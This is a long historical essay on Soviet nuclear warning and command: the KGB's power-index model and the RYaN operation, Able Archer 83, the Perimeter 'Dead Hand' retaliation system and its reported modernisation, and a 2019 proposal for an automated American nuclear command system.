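Suppose an index of danger has three inputs: blood drives (weight 3), lights burning late in ministries (weight 2), and activity at missile bases (weight 5). Each input gets a score from 0 to 10, based on the share of incoming reports that look alarming. The numbers are invented, and a higher score here means more danger, unlike in the KGB's model.

In the first month, officers report everything they see. They send 20 reports on each subject, and two of them look alarming. That is one in ten, so each input scores 1, and the index is 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 out of 100.

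In the second month, headquarters asks for signs of unusual blood drives. The officers send the same two alarming reports but only two of the 18 dull ones. Half the reports on blood drives now look alarming, which raises the score for that input to 5 and the index to 15 + 2 + 5 = 22.

In the third month, headquarters praises the blood-drive reports and asks for similar reports on ministries and bases. All three inputs now score 5. The index reaches 50, even though every report was accurate and nothing has changed in the country the officers are watching.

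If the officers sent twice as many reports, chosen in the same way, the index would still be 50, and headquarters would probably trust it more. To correct it, headquarters would need the missing dull reports, or at least an estimate of how many there were. The KGB took a step in this direction with its 1983 order, which required stations to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. But London often missed the deadline, and when it did report, the officers passed on whatever "evidence" they could find.

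Nobody knows how much this kind of selection affected the real model. The Board states that even trivial items from open sources got into the database. But most of the 40,000 inputs seem to have been statistics, and the Soviet economy really was falling behind, so the score of 45 could have been roughly right as a measure of relative power. Selection is a more serious problem for the operation, because its reports were supposed to reveal what Western governments intended.

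### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, at the end of a much larger series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. Able Archer itself was a command-post exercise, in which staffs exchanged messages and most of the forces they commanded were simulated.

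Parts of the exercise were new that year. A British intelligence summary from March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), reports that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the scenario began with NATO forces already on general alert. This time, messages sent before the exercise moved them from normal readiness to general alert in stages, as a government preparing a real attack might do.

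The Board describes how Soviet forces responded. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November all other flights stopped, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat, and some units were at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. By 11 November the alert seemed to be over.

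Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness to match it. The Board thought he had made the right decision, but on instinct, because nobody had warned commanders in Europe that Soviet leaders might be seriously afraid of an attack. Perroots became more worried as he learned more. In January 1989, just before he retired, he sent a memorandum around the government asking what might have happened if the Americans had started a precautionary alert of their own.

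The memorandum led to the Board's investigation. The State Department printed a transcription of it in an official volume in February 2021. The National Security Archive then sued for a copy of the original and lost on appeal in 2024. Reader Supported News's *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History* reports that the pages on Able Archer were gone when the volume reappeared in January 2025. The article's writer had spent more than a decade at the Archive. In November 2025 the Archive published copies of the missing pages.

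In the CIA's reply to Perroots, two senior officials called the Soviet alert "abnormally high" and the episode "worrisome". They accepted that an officer with less judgement might have recommended an American alert with serious consequences. Their view was much less relaxed than that of the official American estimates of 1984, which had found no genuine Soviet fear of imminent conflict.

### How close it came

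Historians agree that the Soviet military ordered an alert, but they disagree about why it did so and how dangerous the alert was. The Board concluded that Soviet leaders were "genuinely worried", although it found it hard to judge how worried they were. It thought that some forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. Many books go further and describe a world on the brink of nuclear war.

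Miles thinks these books are wrong. He finds that nearly all of them depend on Gordievsky, who told versions of the same story several times. He uses East German and Czechoslovak archives to show that the Soviet Union's allies knew the outline of the exercise in advance and treated it as routine. East Germany's best spy inside NATO reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo spent its next two meetings mostly on domestic business, whereas it had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet pilot shot down the Korean airliner. Miles also notes that the General Staff readily accepted Petrov's judgement that the satellite alarm was false.

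Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The East German briefing that Miles quotes dates from September, and a document from September cannot show how anyone felt in November. Miles argues that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, which would be a strange moment to relax if the officers feared a real attack. By the Board's dates, most flights did not resume until after 10 November. And if Andropov, by now the Soviet leader, was running the country from a hospital bed, as one of his biographers writes, the Politburo's minutes may have missed the important conversations. (His bodyguards remembered no emergency visits.)

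The omission from Soviet memoirs also has a simpler explanation. In a 1990 interview published by the National Security Archive, Marshal Akhromeev did not remember the name Able Archer. He did remember Autumn Forge, which he considered one of NATO's most dangerous exercises, but said he had felt no immediate threat of war.

Both sides also cite General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Strategic Rocket Forces during the exercise. Miles quotes him as saying that Soviet commanders knew it was an exercise and that NATO was not planning a nuclear strike. In the version published by the Archive, Yesin adds that they could not completely rule one out. He recalls that his missile units went on combat alert and headquarters received news of the exercise every six or eight hours.

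The two halves of Yesin's answer are fairly consistent. Soviet commanders probably believed they were watching an exercise and took precautions in case they were wrong. Even the Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, so Miles seems right that the leaders were not about to start a war. He is less convincing when he treats the alert as ordinary signalling. Soviet units had moved nuclear weapons out of storage, and a matching American alert would have given a cautious Soviet commander much stronger reason to expect an attack.

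### Whether the score influenced any decision

There is no evidence that the model played any part in the November alert, and no known order or telegram mentions a score. The reported score for 1984 had still not fallen to the danger threshold, so even an official who trusted the model would have had no reason to act on it.

One sentence in the Board's report seems to contradict this, stating that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. But censors have blacked out the words just before it, which may have named the person who made the claim. The Board then writes that the model was apparently not tied to any military plans. It also found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores. The report's summary makes a stronger claim, describing the program as a way to warn when a pre-emptive attack "might be justified".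 The more cautious passage deserves more weight because it deals directly with what the Board could and could not find.

The case that the model helped start the intelligence operation is stronger. According to *A Cold War Conundrum*, which the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer wrote for the agency in 1997, the KGB used a computer program developed several years earlier to prepare an estimate in early 1981, and Andropov announced the operation that spring. The timing fits, but Andropov had reasons to worry without the model. A new American president was rearming, NATO planned to put Pershing II missiles in Europe, and his technical advisers were telling him that the Soviet economy would keep falling behind.

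Miles also objects that RYaN was still a research project during Able Archer. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. The KGB and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. This timeline is hard to reconcile with a model whose monthly reports had gone to the Politburo since about 1979. The most likely explanation seems to be that there were two programs, one that scored national power from 40,000 inputs and a later one for sorting reports from spies, though no document confirms this.

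If there were two, Miles's evidence is mostly about the later one. He shows that few people thought highly of it. Wolf called RYaN a burdensome waste of time, and even Gordievsky said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

The KGB closed the project in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union ended. By then the economy was collapsing and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. The old index, if accurately calculated, would have been far below 40, but the United States did not attack.

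## Perimeter, or the Dead Hand: how the retaliation system worked

Perimeter's designers planned for a war in which warheads had already exploded on Soviet territory and, despite the KGB's reports and the Oko satellites, the leaders authorized to order retaliation were dead or could not reach anyone.

Perimeter had a command rocket and a trigger to launch it. The rocket was designed to fly over the country and broadcast launch orders by radio to any surviving missiles. There is little doubt that it existed, since Soviet engineers tested it in flight and American intelligence tracked one of the tests. Soviet witnesses have contradicted each other about the trigger since the early 1990s. Some say sensors launched the rockets automatically, while others say a few officers in a bunker had to act before the rockets could launch.

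The name "Dead Hand" adds to the confusion. The engineer Viktor Surikov used it for an automatic launch system that he said he had helped design. A retired Russian colonel has used it for one component of Perimeter. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) uses it for the whole Soviet approach to commanding nuclear forces after an attack. Someone who says the Dead Hand was never built and someone who says it is on duty today can therefore both be right, because they can be referring to different things.

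### From activation to launch

The most detailed account of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build it and spent 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) presents his account as a chain of conditions, and other sources describe the hardware.

Somebody first had to switch the system on. It lay more or less dormant in peacetime, and General Korobushin also told Hines that it would be activated only in a crisis. The sources differ on who would activate it. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that Podvig edited, the supreme commander had to authorise this kind of retaliation in advance. He would probably do so when he issued the preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate. Blair (1993) writes in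 *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* that the General Staff would send the activating message. The two accounts are compatible if the supreme commander gave permission and the General Staff passed it on.

Blair adds that this message contained part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff withheld from lower ranks to prevent unauthorized launches. If so, activation was a physical safeguard as well as a rule, because a bunker crew that tried to launch without it would not have had the complete code.

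Once switched on, the system checked for signs of nuclear explosions. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and overpressure (the jump in air pressure as a blast wave passes). Surikov listed seismic shock, light and radiation, and Thompson gives seismic shock, radiation and air pressure. The overlap suggests that the designers wanted several kinds of evidence at once. An earthquake or a reactor accident could produce one of these signs without a nuclear explosion.

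When Hines's interview turned to earthquakes, however, Korobushin answered that the system was off and did not mention this cross-checking. No combination of sensors could identify whose bomb had exploded, either. One of Moscow's own nuclear interceptors, fired at a false target during a crisis, would have produced a real flash, radiation and a blast wave.

The system then checked whether its line to the General Staff still worked. In Thompson's account, if it did and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone with authority was still alive. If the line did not work, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

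The journalist David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand*, describes these bunkers as hardened concrete globes deep underground, called *shariki* ("little balls"). In a passage quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia’s Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, he gives the same three conditions as Yarynich: permission in advance, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes, and the loss of all communications. If all three were met, the duty officers "could launch the command rockets". Beudot puts the number of officers at three in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper that draws heavily on Hoffman.

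According to Blair, a buried low-frequency antenna then sent the launch order to command rockets up to about 1,000 km away, which recorded their instructions and launched themselves. Korobushin said that their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kg per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos. The extra protection makes sense, because losing the command rockets might have left all the other missiles without a launch order.

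The rockets broadcast the launch order and unlocking codes in flight for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without anyone at their command posts acting. Blair says missiles on trucks could do the same. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, submarines and bombers could probably also pick up the signal, directly or through relay stations, though crews would still have had to fly the bombers.

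Leaving out the missile crews also removed a source of delay. Beudot, citing Hoffman, reports that in earlier exercises many officers who received a launch order tried to phone headquarters to confirm it. Calling was sensible, but it would have been useless once headquarters had been destroyed.

| Step | Condition for going on | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Leaders fear an attack | People: the political leader, the General Staff or both |
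| Detecting explosions | Several kinds of sensor agree | Automatic |
| Checking communications | No contact with the General Staff | Automatic |
| Launching the command rockets | All three conditions above hold | Disputed: the duty crew, or the equipment alone |
| Broadcasting the order | A command rocket is in flight | Automatic |
| Launching the missiles | A surviving missile receives valid codes | Automatic for missiles in silos, and for mobile ones according to Blair |

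In Yarynich's version of the rule, the crew has authority to launch the command rockets only if the system is on, the sensors indicate nuclear explosions, and the line to the General Staff is dead.

Keeping Perimeter off in peacetime was a good precaution against accidents, but the system would have failed if an attack killed the leaders before anybody switched it on. It therefore offered little protection against a strike that came without a preceding crisis or usable warning. Soviet planners presumably thought such a strike unlikely, or expected to have at least the few minutes needed to send the activating message.

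### Eleven years of development

The dates come mostly from Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, an anonymous, roughly translated article. It is not a strong source, but it gives exact dates and index numbers for the equipment, and most of its chronology fits the other accounts.

Perimeter began with a government decree of 30 August 1974, which assigned its command rocket to the Yuzhnoye design bureau. The engineers chose a version of the MR UR-100 missile, which NATO called the SS-17, and replaced its warheads with a radio transmitter from a design bureau at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute. They finished a preliminary design in December 1975. The rocket could determine its own firing direction with a gyrocompass and keep it in memory even if a nuclear explosion shook the silo.

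The first successful launch took place on 26 December 1979. The rocket carried a stand-in for the transmitter, so the flight tested the launch sequence and whether the payload could hold its course, but apparently not whether another missile would respond to the signal.

Military Review gives the flight's range as 4,500 km and its greatest height as 4,000 metres, which must be a slip for 4,000 kilometres. A ballistic flight with the corrected height would last about 48 minutes, near the top of the 20 to 50 minutes given for the broadcast. At its peak, the rocket would be above the horizon for every receiver within about 5,800 km, an area that covers most of the Soviet Union. A transmitter on a tall mast can reach only a few dozen kilometres in a straight line, and it would be an easy target.

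In later tests, orders from the command rocket launched several types of real missile. Engineers also exposed the equipment to simulated nuclear effects at laboratories in Kharkov and Arzamas, and tested it at the Novaya Zemlya nuclear test site. Work on the rocket ended in March 1982, and Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985.

Yarynich also told Thompson that Perimeter came into service in 1985. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) gives 1986, citing the Russian Defence Ministry's website, and Military Review mentions 1983 in another passage. The dates may refer to different milestones, such as the end of testing, the first duty shift and formal acceptance by the military. In any case, Perimeter almost certainly wasn't on duty during the Petrov alarm or Able Archer, both in 1983.

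The Soviet military had at least three kinds of command rocket. Besides the one in silos, it had a mobile version called Gorn ("bugle"), based on the Pioneer missile (SS-20). In December 1990 a regiment began duty with a newer system, Perimeter-RTs, which used modified Topol missiles (SS-25s) that were also mobile.

The damage the system could have done depended on how many missiles survived to receive its signal. According to Beudot, the Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1985, with more than 6,400 warheads. Kalashnikov calculated that two per cent of the missiles would get off the ground after a full-scale attack, which would be 28 missiles. The Rocket Forces' figure of ten per cent would be 140. Command rockets could raise these numbers if broken communications were preventing launches, but they could not help launch a missile whose silo had been destroyed.

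### The exercise of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. Nine years later Blair, who had interviewed designers and operators of Perimeter, described the launches as a rehearsal of the system. He reports that American officials confirmed the main details.

In Blair's reconstruction, the General Staff began the exercise by sending the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. In a real crisis, the message would probably have gone from the staff's underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker at Chekhov, about 65 km to the south. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan, where an SS-18, the largest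 Soviet intercontinental missile, sat in its silo. The SS-18 received the order, launched, and flew to the target area on the Kamchatka peninsula in the Far East.

Military Review describes the same sequence at the receiving end, but it identifies the command rocket as the modified SS-17, while Blair calls it an SS-20. Both types of command rocket existed, so either could be right. Kapustin Yar is slight evidence for Blair's version, because it was the usual test site for shorter-range missiles such as the SS-20.

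The timing suggests otherwise. If command rockets flew for 30 minutes, as Blair writes, this one had already come down when the SS-18 took off 40 minutes after it. The SS-18 may have received its order earlier and waited, or the rocket may have stayed up longer, as the modified SS-17 could have done on its 48-minute trajectory. The evidence isn't good enough to show which.

The exercise showed that an order could travel from a radio station through a rocket to a missile 1,000 km or more away and launch it. This is strong evidence that the radio channel worked, but much weaker evidence about the trigger, because no nuclear weapon had exploded over Moscow. Somebody must have simulated the sensor readings or left them out, and Blair does not say which. An observer watching from space would have seen the same two launches whether an automatic system or an officer had launched the first rocket.

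### Whether anyone had to push a button

In December 1992 Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that Russia had a system that would automatically launch all its remaining missiles even if every command centre and every leader had been destroyed. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would set off the command rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Taken literally, this describes an autonomous weapon, although people had to switch it on first.

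Nine months later, Surikov gave Hines and colleagues a quite different account. He said that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger in which sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. He presented it to the director of his institute and to Oleg Baklanov, the Party secretary in charge of military industry, and both approved. Marshal Akhromeev then turned it down on Korobushin's recommendation, and it was never built.

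Podvig's reference book describes another automatic design, which used a timer. Leaders would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If they did not send an order to stop within a certain time, the command rockets would launch. This was meant to let leaders cancel the retaliation after a false alarm while ensuring that their deaths could not prevent it. The military rejected this design as well, partly because of the risk that nobody could stop the countdown. Yarynich also told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic systems before 1985.

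These designs would have behaved very differently in the same emergency.

| Trigger | The command rockets launch if the system is on and ... | What the sources report |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | no order to stop arrives in time | Planned and rejected (*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*) |
| Sensors alone | sensors report explosions and communications are dead | In place (Korobushin); designed and rejected (Surikov) |
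| Sensors and a crew | sensors report explosions, communications are dead, and the crew acts | In service (Yarynich and Hoffman; Blair, with less freedom for the crew) |

Suppose that the leaders activate the system after a false alarm, and a fire at a telephone exchange then cuts them off. The timer would start a nuclear war. Sensors alone would not, because there have been no explosions. Now suppose that a single Soviet warhead explodes by accident and destroys the communications lines. Sensors alone might start the war this time, and only the third design would leave anybody to wonder why there had been just one explosion. (The timer may have had sensor checks as well, in which case it was less reckless than it sounds.)

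These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In every version, the command rockets launched the missiles directly, so the missile crews did not need to push a button. If Korobushin meant those crews, his remark is consistent with the other accounts. He and Yarynich also agree that the system stayed off outside a crisis. Surikov's story is consistent with the exercise of November 1984, because the military could have rejected an automatic trigger but kept the rocket and its transmitter, which had been ready since 1982.

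Blair's and Yarynich's accounts are also more similar than they seem. Blair writes that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. Yarynich insisted to Thompson that the people in the bunker *can* launch (his emphasis). Both put people at the same point in the chain, but they differ over whether those people decided whether to launch or only carried out a task. Blair's phrase could mean that somebody had to turn a switch before the rockets could fly, in which case that person could refuse, whatever the manual said. It could also mean that the crew only kept the equipment running, in which case their presence was no safeguard.

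Korobushin and Surikov cannot both be right about the trigger, however. Korobushin said sensors set off the rockets in the system then in place. Surikov said nobody built such a trigger, and that Korobushin had argued against it. The military may have turned down Surikov's device and later accepted someone else's, but neither man suggested this.

The dates are inconclusive. Hines inferred that Akhromeev made the decision as chief of the General Staff, a post he took up in September 1984, but Baklanov did not become Party secretary until 1988. Either Surikov was using a title that Baklanov held later, or he was describing a proposed addition to a system that had already been on duty for three years.

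Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Korobushin brought up the Dead Hand to explain why the American plan to strike Soviet leaders "would have been futile", and his argument would have been weaker if the system depended on officers in a bunker who might hesitate. The surviving record is also a set of notes that shifts between "we have a system in place" and what "would have" triggered it, so a word or two may be missing or wrong. Surikov had less to gain, since he was admitting that the military had rejected his design. But he was an engineer, and the General Staff had no duty to tell him what it did afterward.

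Others have sided with Korobushin. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a post on russiandefpolicy, an English-language blog about the Russian military, summarises an article by Mikhail Timoshenko, the retired colonel who used "Dead Hand" for a component of Perimeter. He wrote that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently, although many conditions could block it. The blog reports finding no sign of how he knew this. Military Review and Ryabikhin go further and repeat reports that the central component ran on artificial intelligence, though Ryabikhin calls them unconfirmed. There is no good reason to believe these reports, because every condition that the better witnesses describe is a reading above or below a threshold, which simple electronics could have checked.

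The version with a crew has less support than it appears to. Thompson's account comes largely from Yarynich, Hoffman also relied on him, and the chapter in Podvig's book cites both Yarynich and Blair, who had been writing about Perimeter alongside Yarynich since 1993. Several respectable publications therefore depend heavily on one source, Yarynich, a retired colonel. He was in a position to know, and he believed that talking about Perimeter put him in danger, so he is unlikely to have casually made it up. Surikov, from a different institution, supports him on the most important point, that the military had refused a fully automatic trigger.

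A person probably had to act before the command rockets could launch. Perimeter likely had a human in the loop at activation and again in the bunker, but not after that. This would make it a semi-autonomous system with a very long automatic final stage.

It is harder to say how much the officers in the bunker would have added. Every item on their short checklist would have been satisfied. Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button. Yarynich hoped they might see no point in it with half the world already destroyed, but when Thompson asked what he would do himself, he said he did not know. Petrov had been able to ask his colleagues whether they could see any missiles and to telephone his superiors, whereas the bunker crew would have received authority to launch because nobody was answering.

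### Perimeter since the Cold War

Some accounts say Perimeter left service in June 1995 under the START I arms treaty. Timoshenko attributes the withdrawal to American insistence. These accounts probably confuse one type of rocket with the whole system. According to Military Review, the rockets withdrawn then were the silo-based ones derived from the SS-17. The mobile Perimeter-RTs had been in service since 1990, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes it as still in use after the withdrawal.

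The clearest official statement came in 2011, when General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He did not explain how the trigger worked. In 2018 General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Rocket Forces, said in an interview translated by russiandefpolicy that the system was functioning and had been improved. But he said that by the time it operated, Russia would have only the few weapons that had survived the first strike.

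In November 2020 Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was, according to the Kremlin's record of the meeting (The Moscow Times, 2020). He was talking about the whole command system, of which Perimeter is one part. Podvig had earlier called Perimeter "just another cog in the machine" (Thompson, 2009).

Perimeter returned to the news in September 2026, when reporters from Denmark, Britain and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group in exile, published a joint investigation of a bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on millions of military procurement documents. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government's newspaper, reported the findings, including large deliveries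 of building materials to "Object 1335" between 2018 and 2024. It also quoted Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control specialist, who said the site was a Rocket Forces command post containing Perimeter's control system. Lewis linked the work to Russian worry about growing American capabilities.

The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) reported the findings along with Podvig's objection to the word "reactivated". Podvig accepts that Russia has recently finished a significant upgrade of the bunker, but argues that the system was never switched off for good and so could not be reactivated. He sees no sign that the basic principles of Russian command have changed. In his view, a command system that can survive an attack is a normal part of having nuclear weapons, and building one is not evidence of paranoia. He seems clearly right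 about reactivation, because procurement records can show construction inside a mountain but not that the system had been switched off for good, and Karakayev had said fifteen years earlier that Perimeter was on duty.

In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, which appeared alongside the investigation, Khodorkovsky (2026) reports a more serious claim by one of Perimeter's developers, that modernisation now lets the system proceed without the final human decision once someone has activated it in the relevant mode. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of Putin and founded the Dossier Center, so his article does not independently confirm its work.

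If the developer is right, Russia now has the automatic mode that Akhromeev reportedly refused in the 1980s. This is technically plausible because removing a person from the chain is much easier than building the chain. But Russia could have an automatic mode without planning to use it, and no one can tell from deliveries of building materials which mode the commanders would choose. Podvig's judgement that the principles are unchanged is safer for now, though he too is inferring from the outside.

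## Whether Perimeter made nuclear war less or more likely

Some Soviet insiders thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely, despite its reputation for recklessness. Valery Yarynich, the colonel who helped build it, and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders themselves. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", who would know that revenge was certain whatever happened.

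### The argument for restraint

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders who receive a warning of attack are tempted to fire at once because they fear they won't be able to fire later.
2. If they switch Perimeter on, the surviving missiles will launch even if the leaders die.
3. They therefore lose little by waiting.
4. Waiting also gives them much better evidence, because it is far easier to confirm nuclear explosions at home than launches on another continent.

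Leaders who have Perimeter will wait, and a false alarm will pass harmlessly. According to Thompson, Soviet planners thought the Pershing II missiles in West Germany would leave them only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. If the radar signal was ambiguous, leaders could switch Perimeter on and wait. If a flock of geese had caused the signal, there would be no explosions and the system would stand down.

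The point about evidence is the most convincing, because the sunlight on clouds that caused the Oko satellites' false alarm could not have produced a blast wave near Moscow.

The claim that leaders lose little by waiting is weaker, because Perimeter delivered orders but did not protect the missiles. By General Kalashnikov's pessimistic estimate, about 28 land-based missiles would have launched after a full-scale attack, causing around 130 nuclear explosions if they carried an average number of warheads. That could satisfy a leader who wanted revenge, but not a marshal who wanted to destroy American missiles in their silos, since most of the silos might be empty by then. Perimeter gave such a marshal no reason to wait, and Surikov's testimony suggests that this way of thinking was common.

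Perimeter's effect also depends on how much restraint Soviet leaders needed. If Podvig is right that they planned to wait for explosions anyway, Perimeter could only help them stick to that plan under pressure. It could have made a much bigger difference if they meant to launch on warning, as Korobushin says.

Restraint may not have been the original purpose. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov were speaking more than twenty years after the design work, and Korobushin had said instead that the purpose was to make an attack on the leaders futile. But the rejected version with a timer would have let leaders cancel retaliation after a false alarm, so someone was considering false alarms early on. No leader is known to have used Perimeter for restraint. The Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 seems to have ended because satellites showed no launches, and there is no sign that anyone had switched Perimeter on.

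### What could go wrong once it was on

Invented numbers can illustrate how reliable Perimeter had to be to make nuclear war less likely. Suppose that leaders who receive a convincing false alarm would fire one time in 50 without Perimeter and one time in 200 with it. Perimeter would then prevent 1.5 wars for every 100 false alarms. But leaders would also switch it on in crises without a false alarm. If they switched it on 1,000 times for every 100 false alarms, it would cause more wars than it prevented by launching by mistake more than once in about 670 activations.

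Nobody knows Perimeter's real error rate, and peacetime experience would be a poor guide to it. Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut all happened at once. On an ordinary day that is extremely unlikely, and the system would be off. In a conventional war, a single bombing campaign could both cut the lines to the General Staff and shake the ground near the sensors. Ordinary bombs don't produce the flash and radiation of a nuclear explosion, so a system that required all the signs together should have ignored them. If a bomb hit a reactor or a nuclear weapons store, the outcome would depend on the thresholds in the equipment, which are still secret.

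In a worse case, the sensors are right. Suppose a war in Europe has led to a few nuclear strikes, one of them on a Soviet airfield, and both governments are trying to stop. Then the line to the General Staff fails. Perimeter's conditions are now all met, although nobody has tried to destroy the Soviet Union. Korobushin described the response as the launch of all remaining missiles, and none of the witnesses mentioned a smaller response.

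Switching the system on also carried risks. If Blair is right that the activating message contained part of the unlock codes, sending it would have weakened a safeguard against unauthorised launch at the tensest moment of the crisis. American intelligence might have noticed the message and taken it for preparation to attack.

The General Staff could stop the process as long as its line to the system worked, but probably nobody could stop it once the command rockets were broadcasting. An American offer of a ceasefire might not have reached anyone with the authority to accept it.

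Yarynich answered such worries by saying that at least one person would still be involved. That is a safeguard only if the crew in the bunker could refuse to launch and might do so.

Perimeter probably lowered the risk that a false alarm would start a war but raised the risk that a small nuclear war would become a total one. There have been several serious false alarms since 1945 and no small nuclear wars, which slightly favours the system Yarynich described. A version without a crew would be much harder to defend.

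### Why keep it secret?

In *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that fails to prevent an attack because the Soviets have not yet announced it. The real Soviet government seems to have made the same mistake with Perimeter. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the Reagan presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of the system. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when Perimeter was created, said nobody had told him about it either.

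The restraint argument offers a solution to the puzzle. A secret system can still calm commanders in Moscow who know about it and trust it, even though it cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it.

However, this only explains how Perimeter could be useful while secret, not why Soviet leaders chose to keep it secret. An announced system would have calmed the marshal just as well and might also have deterred Washington. Thompson's other explanation is better. Soviet officials feared that the Americans would work out how to disable the system, which depended on radio signals and a few bunkers that an enemy could try to jam or bomb. The Soviet military was also secretive about nearly everything.

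Secrecy weakened Perimeter as a deterrent. An American planner unaware of the system could still believe that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent retaliation, and Korobushin wanted to make such an attack futile. By 2009 Yarynich himself thought that Russia should publicise the system so that it could deter future enemies as well.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States did learn of Perimeter and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. They give no date or source. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Shultz's ignorance of Perimeter, or with American officials' statements to Hines that they had wanted Soviet leaders to feel personally at risk.

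### The American answer

The United States had the same problem and solved it mostly by relying on people. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes one method, predelegation, in which presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances.

Another was an airborne command post called Looking Glass. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force always had one of these aircraft in the sky, with a crew that could order the missile silos to launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. The United States told the Soviets about it, and Thompson considers it the American equivalent of Perimeter.

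The United States also had command rockets, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System. These were Minuteman missiles with a radio transmitter in place of the warhead, so the hardware was much like Perimeter's. But the American rockets broadcast an order to bomber, submarine and missile crews, who still had to carry it out, whereas Perimeter's could launch missiles in silos directly. The Americans also had seismic and radiation sensors, but according to Thompson they never joined these parts into one retaliation system, because they feared an accident.

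A general in an aircraft could do several things that Perimeter's sensors could not. He could ask other commanders what they had seen, order a limited response, or wait. But he might also misjudge the situation, and predelegation gives more people the chance to do so. Human safeguards can fail in duller ways too. Thompson reports that when the Pentagon ordered numerical locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, Strategic Air Command found them irritating and set all the codes to zeros. (The Air Force has since denied this.)

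People who fear losing control of their forces still seem drawn to both the American and the Soviet solution. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes war games run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, in which players faced a threat to their own nuclear command system. Some delegated launch authority to officers at the missile sites. Others wanted to automate the launch decision completely, and this happened often enough to disturb Schneider. The games were short and the players rarely explained how the automation would work, so the results are better evidence of an impulse than of what a government would do.

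### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued for automation. They wrote that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time for a decision, perhaps to six minutes. They saw three conventional options for the United States: building forces better able to survive a first strike, adopting a policy of pre-emption, or putting its own fast weapons near its enemies' borders to force them to negotiate. Their fourth option was a command system based on artificial intelligence (AI). The president would choose responses in advance, and the computer would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct it.

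Despite the title, the American system would be very different from Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions. It would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. The argument that such a system protects against false alarms depends on waiting for explosions, so it would not apply here. The American system would be closer to launch on warning, with the president's decision made beforehand.

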